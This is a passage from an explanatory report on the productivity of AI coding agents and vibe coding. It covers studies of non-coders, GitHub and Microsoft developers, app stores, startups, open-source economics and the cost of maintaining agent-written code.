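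Programming knowledge and domain knowledge probably both help, and which matters more likely depends on the task. For the office manager's lunch orders, knowing whether the caterer charges for late cancellations matters more than knowing how to write a loop. But knowing that databases have access rules would help her more if she wanted to keep her colleagues' allergies private.

### A trial with 2,556 people who don't code

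A much larger experiment may soon provide better evidence. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) is a registered trial that took place in August 2026 at a large IT services and consulting company in India. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. Of those assigned, 2,556 were "non-coders" from departments such as sales and marketing, and most of these non-coders had no formal coding skills.

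Each participant had two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The tasks involved adding features to an internal document-management application whose code had never been online, so neither the participants nor the models could have seen it before. Developers and senior technical staff worked without AI, with a weaker assistant (GitHub Copilot limited to Claude Haiku), or with a stronger one that could also use the more capable Sonnet and Opus models.

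Participants received precise written requirements in one block and, in the other, a transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague described the same needs informally. Bennett and colleagues expect AI to help less with the interview transcripts, because someone first has to work out what the colleague wants.

The study graded the code with automated tests that participants could not see. This is clearly better than asking a model to judge a transcript, because code that fails silently loses points. However, participants were told how many tests each submission had passed, which is more feedback than an office manager using a coding agent gets.

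Before the trial, Bennett and colleagues measured six things that might determine how much a person gains from AI:

- knowledge of coding, in a timed test
- years of professional experience
- the share of the working week spent on this kind of work
- knowledge and use of AI
- reasoning with unfamiliar patterns
- working memory, the ability to hold information in mind

They predict that AI will help more when any of these is higher, and that its benefit will grow more with reasoning and memory than with knowledge and experience. The list doesn't include knowledge of the software's subject, so the trial can test whether coding knowledge still helps someone using an agent, but not whether an accountant's knowledge of accounting helps more.

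The researchers gave all the non-coders AI because they thought it unfair to make them program without it. The analysis assumes that non-coders would have scored zero on their own, which is probably close to the truth but affects the comparison with developers. If a non-coder scores 0.30 with AI, and a developer scores 0.50 without it and 0.70 with it, AI's measured effect is larger for the non-coder (0.30 compared with 0.20), although the developer's program is much better. For someone deciding whether an untrained colleague can build a tool, the scores with AI are more useful than the gains.

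Bennett and colleagues also made the set of tasks harder by removing any that the strongest available model solved on its first attempt from the written requirements, so pasting the requirements in once was unlikely to be enough. A non-coder who did badly on these tasks might still be able to build a simple booking page.

The registry lists no paper from the trial, and a search found no published results. When the results are published, the non-coders' scores will show how often people without formal coding skills can produce code that passes tests they did not write.

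## 2026: from more code to software that is shipped and used

Code that passes its tests may never reach users. Somebody has to fit it into the rest of a program, decide that it is ready, publish it and find people who want it. If agents speed up only the coding, a large increase in code could lead to a much smaller increase in software that people use.

Demirer and colleagues measured this difference for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They counted each developer's output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, for up to 30 weeks after the developer adopted an AI tool, whereas METR's timed trials recorded hours per task.

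### Did people adopt the tools because they were busy?

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside developers, and autonomous agents that deliver a finished task as a pull request. The autocomplete users subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it offered no other AI tool. The agent users started in 2025 with Claude Code, Codex or Copilot's agents, and many used both kinds of agent. The researchers credited autonomous agents with the work in their pull requests, and interactive agents with the increase in all other work.

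People often adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which can make the tool seem to increase output more than it does. To reduce this bias, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier who had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. Before adoption, the two groups' output followed the same trend at every stage.

They also ran the analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, had a burst of activity that soon faded. Users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, settled at about 23% more commits. Docker itself may make people more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the increase that could come from adopting a tool at a busy time. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, well above that limit. Autocomplete raised them by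 36%, so busy periods could explain a larger share of its effect, although the earlier company trials also found a gain.

The researchers could see only public projects. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has records that include private ones. According to those records, the study's method found about 24% of the people who used autonomous agents in November 2025, but captured 73% of those people's agent activity.

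### From lines of code to releases

The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. "Projects" is the number of different projects a developer worked on in a week. The last column adds up the effects of all three generations.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
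| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Together, the tools led to about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. Autonomous agents are an exception to the steady decline because they directly raise the number of pull requests by opening them themselves. The researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't publish a release on their own.

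Some of the largest numbers probably exaggerate what developers achieved. Agents tend to write long-winded code, which raises line counts without adding anything useful. The percentages are also averages of individual changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. But the least active group had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, so it gained about one extra commit a week, while the most active group gained about 13.

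The 30% increase in releases covers only developers who had already published something in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. Depending on the tool, they made up only 7% to 25% of adopters. The figure therefore leaves out anyone who published a first release with an agent's help. It also doesn't measure the size of releases, so a developer who still publishes once a month but puts twice as much into each version would show no increase.

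Releases also rose by different amounts depending on the product: by 29% among Claude Code users, by about 1% with Copilot's interactive agent, and not at all with Codex. The average of 20% therefore depends heavily on which tools are in the sample. The people who chose each tool may have differed, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the products.

The last column is also approximate, because the researchers did not follow the same people through all three generations. The numbers are already becoming outdated. Among the first Claude Code users, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 model in November 2025.

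Even with these reservations, the decline is too large and regular to dismiss. It also appears with autocomplete, where developers accept or reject each suggestion, so agents that write needlessly long code can't be the only cause.

### Why more code leads to few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and new work of its own. A pull request, for example, needs both new code and somebody to check it. If AI produces more code but people do no more checking, unchecked code piles up.

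How badly code piles up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Above one, plenty of one input can largely replace the other. The researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

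Suppose a colleague of the office manager in IT has to check every home-made tool before staff may use it. Let X be the amount of new software waiting for her, H the work she puts into checking, and Y the amount of approved software. If X and H have equal weights, the model gives:

Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only for illustration.

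At first, X, H and Y all equal 1. Agents then triple the amount of new software, while the colleague does as much checking as before:

Y = (0.5 × 3⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) = (0.0185 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

So tripling the amount of new software leads to only about 24% more approved software, barely above the 21% from doubling it. As X grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so extra software alone cannot raise the output of this stage by more than 26%. Doubling the checking as well would help far more, since Y is about 2.3 when X is 3 and H is 2.

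In the version that best fits the autocomplete results, the earlier stage's output has a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Unlimited input can then raise any one stage's output by at most about 59%. This limit applies at every stage, so the gains shrink from one stage to the next. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the fitted model gives about 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. Even unlimited lines of code would give only about 9% more releases, because the later stages limit the gain.

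Interactive agents did better than that, with 20% more releases. The researchers think this is because agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. If so, agents that get better at reviewing and combining code could raise releases much more than agents that just write more of it.

The model is a plausible explanation, but the researchers don't claim that it describes how software is actually made. They fitted two numbers to five results, and other models might fit as well. They also held human work at each stage constant, although in practice a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time checking it.

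In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies could make their teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. The advice follows from the model, but the study did not test whether companies that follow it release more software.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

At Microsoft, the gain in finished work was smaller but lasted. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. From January to April 2026, early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

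To estimate what would have happened without the agents, the researchers randomly divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and averaged each group's daily output. They fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data to find how the adopters' output usually moved with that of the ten groups. They then used the groups' output from 5 January onward to predict the adopters' output over the same period, and compared the prediction with what the adopters actually merged. Anything that affected everyone, such as holidays, cancels out.

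The comparison would not remove the effect of a product launch that affected only the adopters. The researchers tested for such problems by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025. The estimated change was then −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, so the method did not produce a false gain that time. But the adopters started using the agents in the first week of the rollout, and engineers who need persuading may gain less.

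The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the Cursor projects that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, the extra output had disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, they studied a newer generation of tools. Second, He and colleagues averaged over whole projects, so the measured gain may have shrunk as less enthusiastic developers took up Cursor, while the Microsoft study also compared engineers with themselves. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from Copilot.

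In a second analysis, the researchers compared different weeks of the same engineer's work. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. People probably also use agents more in weeks with a lot of easy work, so the researchers treat this as an association, not proof that agents caused the increase.

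An earlier study at the company, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), dealt with part of that problem. It followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks without it, after controlling for the hours they spent coding and browsing the web. Their teammates' output barely changed in those weeks, so a team-wide deadline does not explain the rise. The number of pull requests that changed seven or more files rose by 70%, so engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, unusually easy or exciting work could still increase both Copilot use and output in a given week.

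Everyone who wrote the two papers works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. This matters most for the rollout study's finding that pull requests rose by 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and by 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers note that engineers may have used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI may suit the way Microsoft operates.

### What the extra pull requests cost

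Companies pay for agents largely by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, a large organisation's bill can reach millions of dollars a year. They quote a Fortune report about a Meta employee who used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost more than $1.4 million.

That employee was the company's heaviest user, so the figure is a poor guide to an ordinary engineer. The paper doesn't include Microsoft's own spending or a cost per pull request. For an engineer who usually merges ten pull requests a month, a 24% increase would be 2.4 extra. If her tokens cost $600 a month, each extra pull request would cost $250, not counting review time. That cost is easier to justify for a change that stops customers from losing their orders than for one that moves a button.

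Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not try to estimate the value of the extra work, and they acknowledge that counting merged pull requests may miss a loss of quality. Their result also stops at the fourth of Demirer's six stages, so a 24% rise in merged changes could mean a much smaller rise in what Microsoft's customers receive. The figure also leaves out upkeep after release.

### More new apps, but no more use of them

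App stores record when an app appears and roughly how many people use it, so their data show what happens after release. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four of them: the stores for iPhone apps, Android apps and Chrome browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

New iPhone apps increased most. Between 30,000 and 50,000 appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google's Android store, monthly releases fell from more than 120,000 in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

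The timing fits the spread of agents, but the store data have no control group. The rise in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common, and the researchers suggest that autocomplete may already have been enough for such simple programs. Some of the new apps may also exist because people wanted AI products rather than because AI made apps easier to build.

To measure use, the researchers added up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. For iPhone apps, they had to use the number of ratings. If people had been using the extra apps, these totals should have risen. They stayed about the same for iPhone and Android apps and fell for Chrome extensions, where they had already been falling before agents arrived.

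A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The increase was smaller for Android apps.

Demirer and colleagues leave two explanations open. The extra apps may be poor, perhaps because AI makes it easy to publish apps without enough testing or improvement. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but harder to find, because the number of apps has doubled while people's attention and the top places in search results have not. The data can't show which explanation is right, and both could be true. Good new apps may also not have had time to become known, since there is barely a year of data from after agents became common.

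The researchers go too far in concluding, from the larger share of new apps with hardly any users, that people have not gained from finding apps that suit them better. If the share of new iPhone apps reaching ten ratings fell from 21% of 40,000 a month to 14% of 100,000, the number doing so would still rise from 8,400 to 14,000. These figures are rough, and the lower share may not apply to the busiest month, but they show that more apps could be finding a small audience even as the share that do so falls. Many people also use apps without rating them.

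### Tools that no store lists

None of these counts includes the office manager's booking page, because it isn't in an app store or on GitHub. Even if all 12 of her colleagues used it every day, it would look like a failure by app-store standards.

People without training often build this kind of private or internal tool. In Zapier's survey, 44% of the untrained builders had made nothing for customers or the public. Demirer's study of developers would have missed most of the other 56% too. It required a record of public commits from at least 11 weeks before someone adopted an AI tool, and left out products such as Replit and Lovable because they are aimed mainly at non-developers.

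The flat use of new apps is therefore no evidence that software made by untrained people goes unused. But the missing data don't show that it is useful either, because a booking page leaves little trace whether it is popular or abandoned.

The bottleneck may also work differently for her. She has no reviewer and no release procedure, so she can give her colleagues a new version a minute after the agent finishes it. In the model's terms, she skips most of the checking stage rather than speeding it up, so a page can go into use while strangers can still read her colleagues' allergies.

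### Did founders without technical training gain as much?

People who start a business with AI-built software do need strangers to use it. In *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) studied 45,226 new ventures that launched between January 2021 and December 2024 on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. The figures here come from the paper's May 2026 revision.

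The researchers could not see which founders used AI, so they compared types of product. They used a program to sort products into 310 groups by description, and a language model to rate how much of the development AI could do in each group. AI could do nearly all the work in some groups, part of it in others that still needed people with expertise, and little in the rest, which served as the control group. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare launches before and after October 2022, when AI coding tools began to spread.

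Launches rose by 15% for products where AI could do nearly all the work and by 19% where it could do part of it. When Cao and Bhatia counted only ventures whose websites still had visitors a year later, the increase was 11% for products AI could partly automate. For those where it could do nearly all the work, the increase was small and not statistically significant. As in the app stores, many of the extra products did not last.

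The 11% came entirely from ventures in which at least one founder had a degree in engineering, computing, mathematics or physics, or had recently worked in a technical job. For ventures without such a founder, the effect was close to zero, and the difference between the two groups was too large to put down to chance.

Cao and Bhatia found a similar pattern among 2,506 ventures that had launched before the tools spread. Ventures with partly automatable products and mostly engineers on their first teams saw website visits more than double compared with the control group. Other ventures showed no clear gain. The researchers think AI takes over routine coding, leaving engineers more time for problems it can't solve, such as security and overall system design.

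This is relevant evidence about people without training, but only indirect evidence about vibe coding as the term is now used. The ventures launched before Claude Code and Codex existed, when most AI help with code came from autocomplete and chatbots. Agents can do much more than those tools for someone who can't program. A technical background is also only a rough sign of programming skill.

The jump in demand for AI products after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could also have helped the technical founders, since people with technical backgrounds may have been better able to meet it, whether a person or AI wrote their code. Matching the control group by month does not rule out this explanation if the demand was mainly for partly automatable products.

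Cao and Bhatia suggest that fully automatable products did so badly because customers can use AI to build them instead of buying them. An office manager who makes her own booking page, for example, may be one fewer customer for a start-up that sells booking pages. The start-up's failure would appear in the data, but her page, which does the same job at little cost, would not.

Kim and Kang's *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists (Extended Abstract)* covers more than 160,000 Product Hunt launches. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of people working alone, but teams still took most of the top places. AI may let one person do the work of launching a product without supplying everything a good team brings, or people with the best ideas may find it easier to attract partners.

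### A trial with teams of founders

A randomised trial could avoid much of this guesswork, because the researchers would decide who gets the better tools. Choi and Liu (2025), in *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, registered a trial to run at a hackathon on 8 and 9 September 2025, where teams would build software to a deadline. They planned to recruit 150 teams of founders and give a random half unlimited access to advanced AI agents and the other half only basic agent functions.

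The main outcomes were how close each team came to a working product, how original the product was and how good the team's plan for selling it was. Choi and Liu planned to measure these with scores from experts and other participants, and with the teams' own reports. They would study how the teams had worked with the agents from usage records.

More than a year after the planned event, the registry lists no results and a search found none, so it isn't clear whether the trial went ahead as planned.

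Every team was to have some AI, so the results, if they appear, will show whether unlimited agents help more than limited ones. The registration includes no plan to compare founders who can program with founders who can't. Judges at a two-day event also can't tell whether anyone will be using the products a year later. Many of the extra ventures on Product Hunt had lost their visitors within a year.

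## How time saved is weighed against maintenance costs

Once people use a program, somebody has to keep it working. The hours this takes count against the hours that an agent saved in building it. Over the program's life, the balance is:

net hours = B − R − mT − F − pC

B is the building time saved, R the extra time spent on review, m the extra upkeep per month, and T the number of months people use the program. F is the tool fees, converted into hours of pay. The last term is p, the chance of a serious failure, multiplied by C, the resulting loss in hours.

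The formula suits a developer who would have written the program anyway. The office manager would not have written hers otherwise, so she saves no building time. She spends H hours making her page, which then saves her s hours a month, so sT − H replaces B.

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) set out a similar calculation for organisations that could build a tool instead of buying one. They add the cost of moving data out of the old product and compare the total with a subscription's price and its integration, administration and lock-in costs. They give no estimates, but list what a proper test would have to record. Better agents may well make building cheaper, but Malo and colleagues leave open whether they also reduce the costs of checking, maintenance and failure.

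Researchers have measured the early terms much better than the later ones.

| Term | Trained developers | People without training |
|---|---|---|
| Building time saved | Timed trials, the latest too weak to show the size | No trial |
| Extra review | About 9% of working time with AI in METR's first trial | One case: over 24 hours of testing for the school-trip app |
| Upkeep | Counts of later fixes and changes, rarely hours | No measurements |
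| Tool fees | Companies know their bills, but Microsoft's researchers gave no cost per pull request | Usually the price of a subscription |
| Chance of failure | Counts of flaws and reverted changes | Counts of exposed databases |
| Cost of failure | Guesses | Guesses |

Maintenance time is the biggest gap in the evidence, because maintenance continues for as long as the program is in use. Studies have measured increases in code complexity, but these can't be converted into hours of maintenance work, and Borg's experiment timed only one change to a small program.

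### Maintenance's share of the cost

The usual figures for maintenance are older than coding agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a decades-old analysis by Barry Boehm that put maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 estimate that about 90% of the software life cycle is related to maintenance.

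If maintenance makes up 70% of a program's total cost, halving the cost of building it saves only 15% of the total, and a rise of about 21% in maintenance costs would cancel the saving. If maintenance makes up 90%, the saving is 5%, and a rise of less than 6% would cancel it.

These shares come from software that organisations ran for years, and they include work on new features that the owners wanted. A script that someone uses twice and deletes needs almost no maintenance. The old figures are a good reason to ask about the upkeep of a booking page, but they shouldn't be used to estimate it.

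### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose an agent saves a developer 30 hours of building, but its code is harder to work with than her own would have been and adds 2 hours of upkeep a month. Ignoring other factors, the extra upkeep cancels the saving after 15 months. She is 18 hours ahead if her company retires the program after six months, but 42 hours behind if it runs for three years. A 10% chance of losing 50 hours to a failure would reduce the expected saving by 5 hours, so the upkeep would cancel it after 12.5 months.

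Suppose the office manager spends 20 hours building her page. It saves her 3 hours a month and needs 1 hour of upkeep, so she gains 2 hours a month and recovers the 20 hours after 10 months. After two years she is 28 hours ahead. But if the page breaks for good after six months, she has gained only 12 hours and is 8 hours behind.

The developer saved time only at the start and spends time on maintenance every month, so her net saving shrinks the longer the program is in use. The office manager spent time at the start and saves time every month, so she gains more the longer her tool lasts. An agent is therefore a safer choice for a developer's short-lived prototype than for a program that will run for ten years, while an untrained person needs her tool to last long enough to make up for the time she first spent on it.

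If the office manager's page either breaks for good at six months or runs for two years, building it is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of the early break is below about 78%. This assumes that a broken page simply stops working. If it silently overpays the caterer or exposes her colleagues' allergies, the harm could be far greater than 8 lost hours.

The time she spends on maintenance may also grow. If it reaches 3 hours a month, the page no longer saves her any time and she should stop using it, however long she spent building it.

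If each of her 12 colleagues also saves a quarter of an hour a month, the time saved makes up for the time spent on the page in four months instead of ten. But a failure then disrupts 13 people's work, and some of them may have forgotten how they ordered lunch before.

It also matters whether anyone can repair the page. Suppose it breaks after 6 months, and a colleague in IT could understand and fix it in 6 hours. If it then ran for another 18 months, it would save a further 36 hours, so the repair would be worthwhile for the company. But the time saved would go to the office manager, not to IT, so an IT department with its own deadlines might reasonably refuse.

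In *Artifical Debt*, Brent (2026) describes how his cousin vibe coded a web app for a local basketball club. About a year later, two days before an important game, the app stopped working and his cousin could not fix it by prompting. He phoned Brent, a developer, who declined to debug an unfamiliar app in a hurry and could only suggest trying another agent. Brent doesn't say whether this worked. This is a single anecdote from a blog, but it shows how a builder who can't repair an app may depend on somebody who never agreed to maintain it.

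### Extra work for experienced developers

In open-source projects, a few experienced people have to check everyone else's changes. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines how GitHub Copilot affected this work in projects owned by Microsoft. Copilot's June 2021 preview officially supported only five programming languages, so the study compared 1,660 projects that mainly used those languages with 1,095 that used others, from a year before the preview to a year after.

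Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests. Contributors also made 2.4% more changes to pull requests after submitting them, with the number of pull requests held constant. Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a sign of technical debt, but it may be closer to a sign of debt avoided, since contributors did the work before the code became part of the project.

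The study's main finding is that commits rose by 43.5% among the quarter of contributors who had been least active, while the most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core contributors, made 19% fewer commits and did 6.5% more reviews. They estimate that each core contributor did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year.

Ten reviews seem far too few to take as much time as 164 commits, so something else probably explains much of the fall in commits. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, and the difference in reviewing between core contributors and everyone else was significant only at the 10% level. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data can support. The data also come from the period when AI tools autocompleted code, before agents let people submit far more of it with less effort. The burden on reviewers could be heavier now, but this study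 can't show that.

Some maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, have cut back on what they accept. Xu and colleagues note that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reports of security faults in January 2026 after a flood of useless AI-generated reports. These reports took almost no effort to produce, but a maintainer had to read each one.

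### A model of vibe coding and open source

The office manager's page probably relies on open-source packages that her agent chose and that she has never heard of. Their maintainers often earn nothing directly from users, but they benefit when people read the documentation, report bugs and discover paid products or services. If an agent reads the documentation instead, people can use a package without its maintainer gaining anything.

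Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of this problem. In the model, AI makes software cheaper to develop, which encourages people to start new projects. It also reduces the reward per user, which discourages them. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, and maintainers earn only from direct users, then:

reward that remains = 1 − v

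reward needed to keep as many people developing packages = (1 − v)^ω

Both are fractions of the reward before vibe coding. The exponent ω depends on how much existing software helps people write new software, how easily users switch between packages, how widely packages differ in quality, and how readily users switch between direct and AI use. With Koren and colleagues' preferred values, ω is about 0.1.

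If 70% of use goes through AI, maintainers keep only 30% of their previous reward. They need less than before because development has become cheaper, but they still need about 89% (0.3^0.1). To close the gap, each AI-assisted user would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user, or 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources such as grants, which don't depend on how people use a package.

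The bleak result depends heavily on the assumption that only direct users reward developers. In a version where developers use AI but everyone still deals with projects directly, more people develop packages and average quality rises. Some of the inputs are also rough. For example, the figure for how easily users switch between packages comes from a study of video games.

The paper's best real example is Tailwind CSS, a package for styling web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, while downloads kept rising. That fits the model closely, but one hard-hit business doesn't show what happens to projects that companies or foundations fund.

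There is no sign yet of fewer packages. Malo and colleagues found that new packages for the programming language Python grew by 23% a year after February 2025, compared with 1% in the two years before, and new packages for Rust by 123%, compared with 19%. The model predicts a decline only in the long run, so this growth doesn't refute it. Many of the new packages may also be unmaintained.

If maintainers do stop maintaining their packages, some of that work will pass to the people who use them. The office manager would notice only when her page stopped working, and she would not notice a missing security fix.

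### Who looks after tools built at work?

A search found no study that followed tools built by untrained staff and recorded how often organisations rewrote them, abandoned them or passed them to IT, or how many hours this took. Most available figures come from companies that sell ways to build or manage such tools.

According to Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026), 79% of technology leaders at large UK companies spend at least a tenth of their innovation budgets on developing, integrating, maintaining or repairing isolated applications. Shepherd (2026) covers the same survey in *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion*. Shepherd's headline goes well beyond the 79% figure, which combines building with upkeep and so would include a company that spent the whole tenth on new apps. Appian, which sells a platform for building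 business applications, commissioned the survey.

Retool's *Build vs buy* reports on 817 Retool customers and other builders. 60% of the builders had released a tool without official IT oversight in the past year. An IT department can't budget for a tool it doesn't know about, and may first hear of it when it breaks. In Retool's *ai governance report 2026*, 93% of senior technology and security leaders were at least somewhat concerned about vibe-coded internal tools, and 38% ranked them among their top operational risks. Their concern may be justified, especially after the exposed databases of 2025 and 2026, but these percentages don't measure what the tools cost.

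Replacing a purchased product with one built in-house also moves maintenance into the organisation, because a subscription usually covers updates and support. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. Nobody checked whether the replacements worked or what they cost to run. National figures show no broad move away from buying, as packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025.

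The case for building a tool is strongest when nobody else would have supplied one. *Vibe Coding in Production* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) describes university problems that are too small for a six-figure contract but too complex for a spreadsheet, and suggests that the people who understand them could build the software in 60 hours. At the office manager's hypothetical gain of 2 hours a month, it would take two and a half years to recover that time. If a tool saved ten people 3 hours a month each and needed the same hour of upkeep, it would take just over two months.

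### Could agents do the maintenance?

These calculations assume that people do the upkeep. If agents can maintain a program, or rebuild it from scratch when it breaks, people avoid much of that work. Suppose the office manager's page breaks after six months, and an agent rebuilds it with only 4 hours of her time for directing and testing the work. After two years she has saved 24 hours overall, whereas she would have lost 8 if she had abandoned the page when it broke.

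Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, provide the best evidence that agents repair their own work. They followed 4,505 merged pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects for 30 days each. Only 4.5% needed a fix that they could link to the original change, and the agent that made the change opened 69.6% of those fixes. In about three-quarters of the fixes that agents opened, agents also wrote every commit.

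Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' pull requests needed fixing, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests.

Two other studies found that people still do most of the upkeep. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of later commits to files that agents had created, and Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. These results are compatible with Takerngsaksiri's, because Sawada's and Rahman's studies counted every kind of change, including new features, over at least five months. Agents may repair early mistakes while people do most of the later work. The true human share is probably lower, since a developer can have an agent write a change and commit it under her own name. When Rahman and colleagues credited agents with commits that named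 an agent as co-author, the human share fell to 83.7%.

It is less clear how much upkeep agents' code needs. Sawada and colleagues found that agent-written files received about half as many commits as human-written ones in their first month. The code may have been good, or developers may have avoided changing code they didn't understand. Rahman and colleagues analysed the same data in 88 ways to see how much the method mattered. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, usually lasted at least as long as people's code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. Comparisons within the same projects could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

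*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they changed them to fix bugs at a 49% higher rate. The absolute difference was small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues found that this kind of result depends on how researchers decide which changes are fixes. When they used language models to classify the changes and corrected for the models' errors, about a quarter of the changes to each kind of code were fixes.

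Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more upkeep relative to people's code in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each 10-point rise in the percentage of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more upkeep for agents' code relative to people's. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too, so the missing reviews may not be the cause. The finding is still a warning for anyone who never reviews code.

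Agents may also struggle to build on one another's work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four models on four sets of tasks. The models did worse more often when extending agents' code than when extending people's. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of trouble was that the agents' code behaved slightly differently from the human version. This fits the earlier experiment in which agents' code was as good a starting point as people's if it still passed all the old tests. Each trial covered only two changes in a row, but a page in daily use may go through dozens.

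Written instructions could help agents with later changes, but people would have to keep them up to date. In a sample of company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that developers had never changed 73.8% of the instruction and settings files after first saving them.

Rebuilding avoids the problem of tangled code, and agents can now do it very quickly. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, 12 open-source applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. Its contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development, but the applications' median rating in the project's own plans is 50% ready for real work. Small tools are a more realistic target. The recent models that Malo and colleagues selected scored between 86% and 92% on a test of building web apps from short descriptions. These scores average the results of tests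 within each app, so they don't mean that nine apps in ten were completely right.

A rebuilt program also needs testing again. For the school-trip app, testing took far longer than building. The office manager would have to move her bookings and orders across and check that the new version handled overlapping bookings and cancelled lunches correctly. She might manage this in an afternoon if she has kept a list of checks, but otherwise she may have to find the same faults again.
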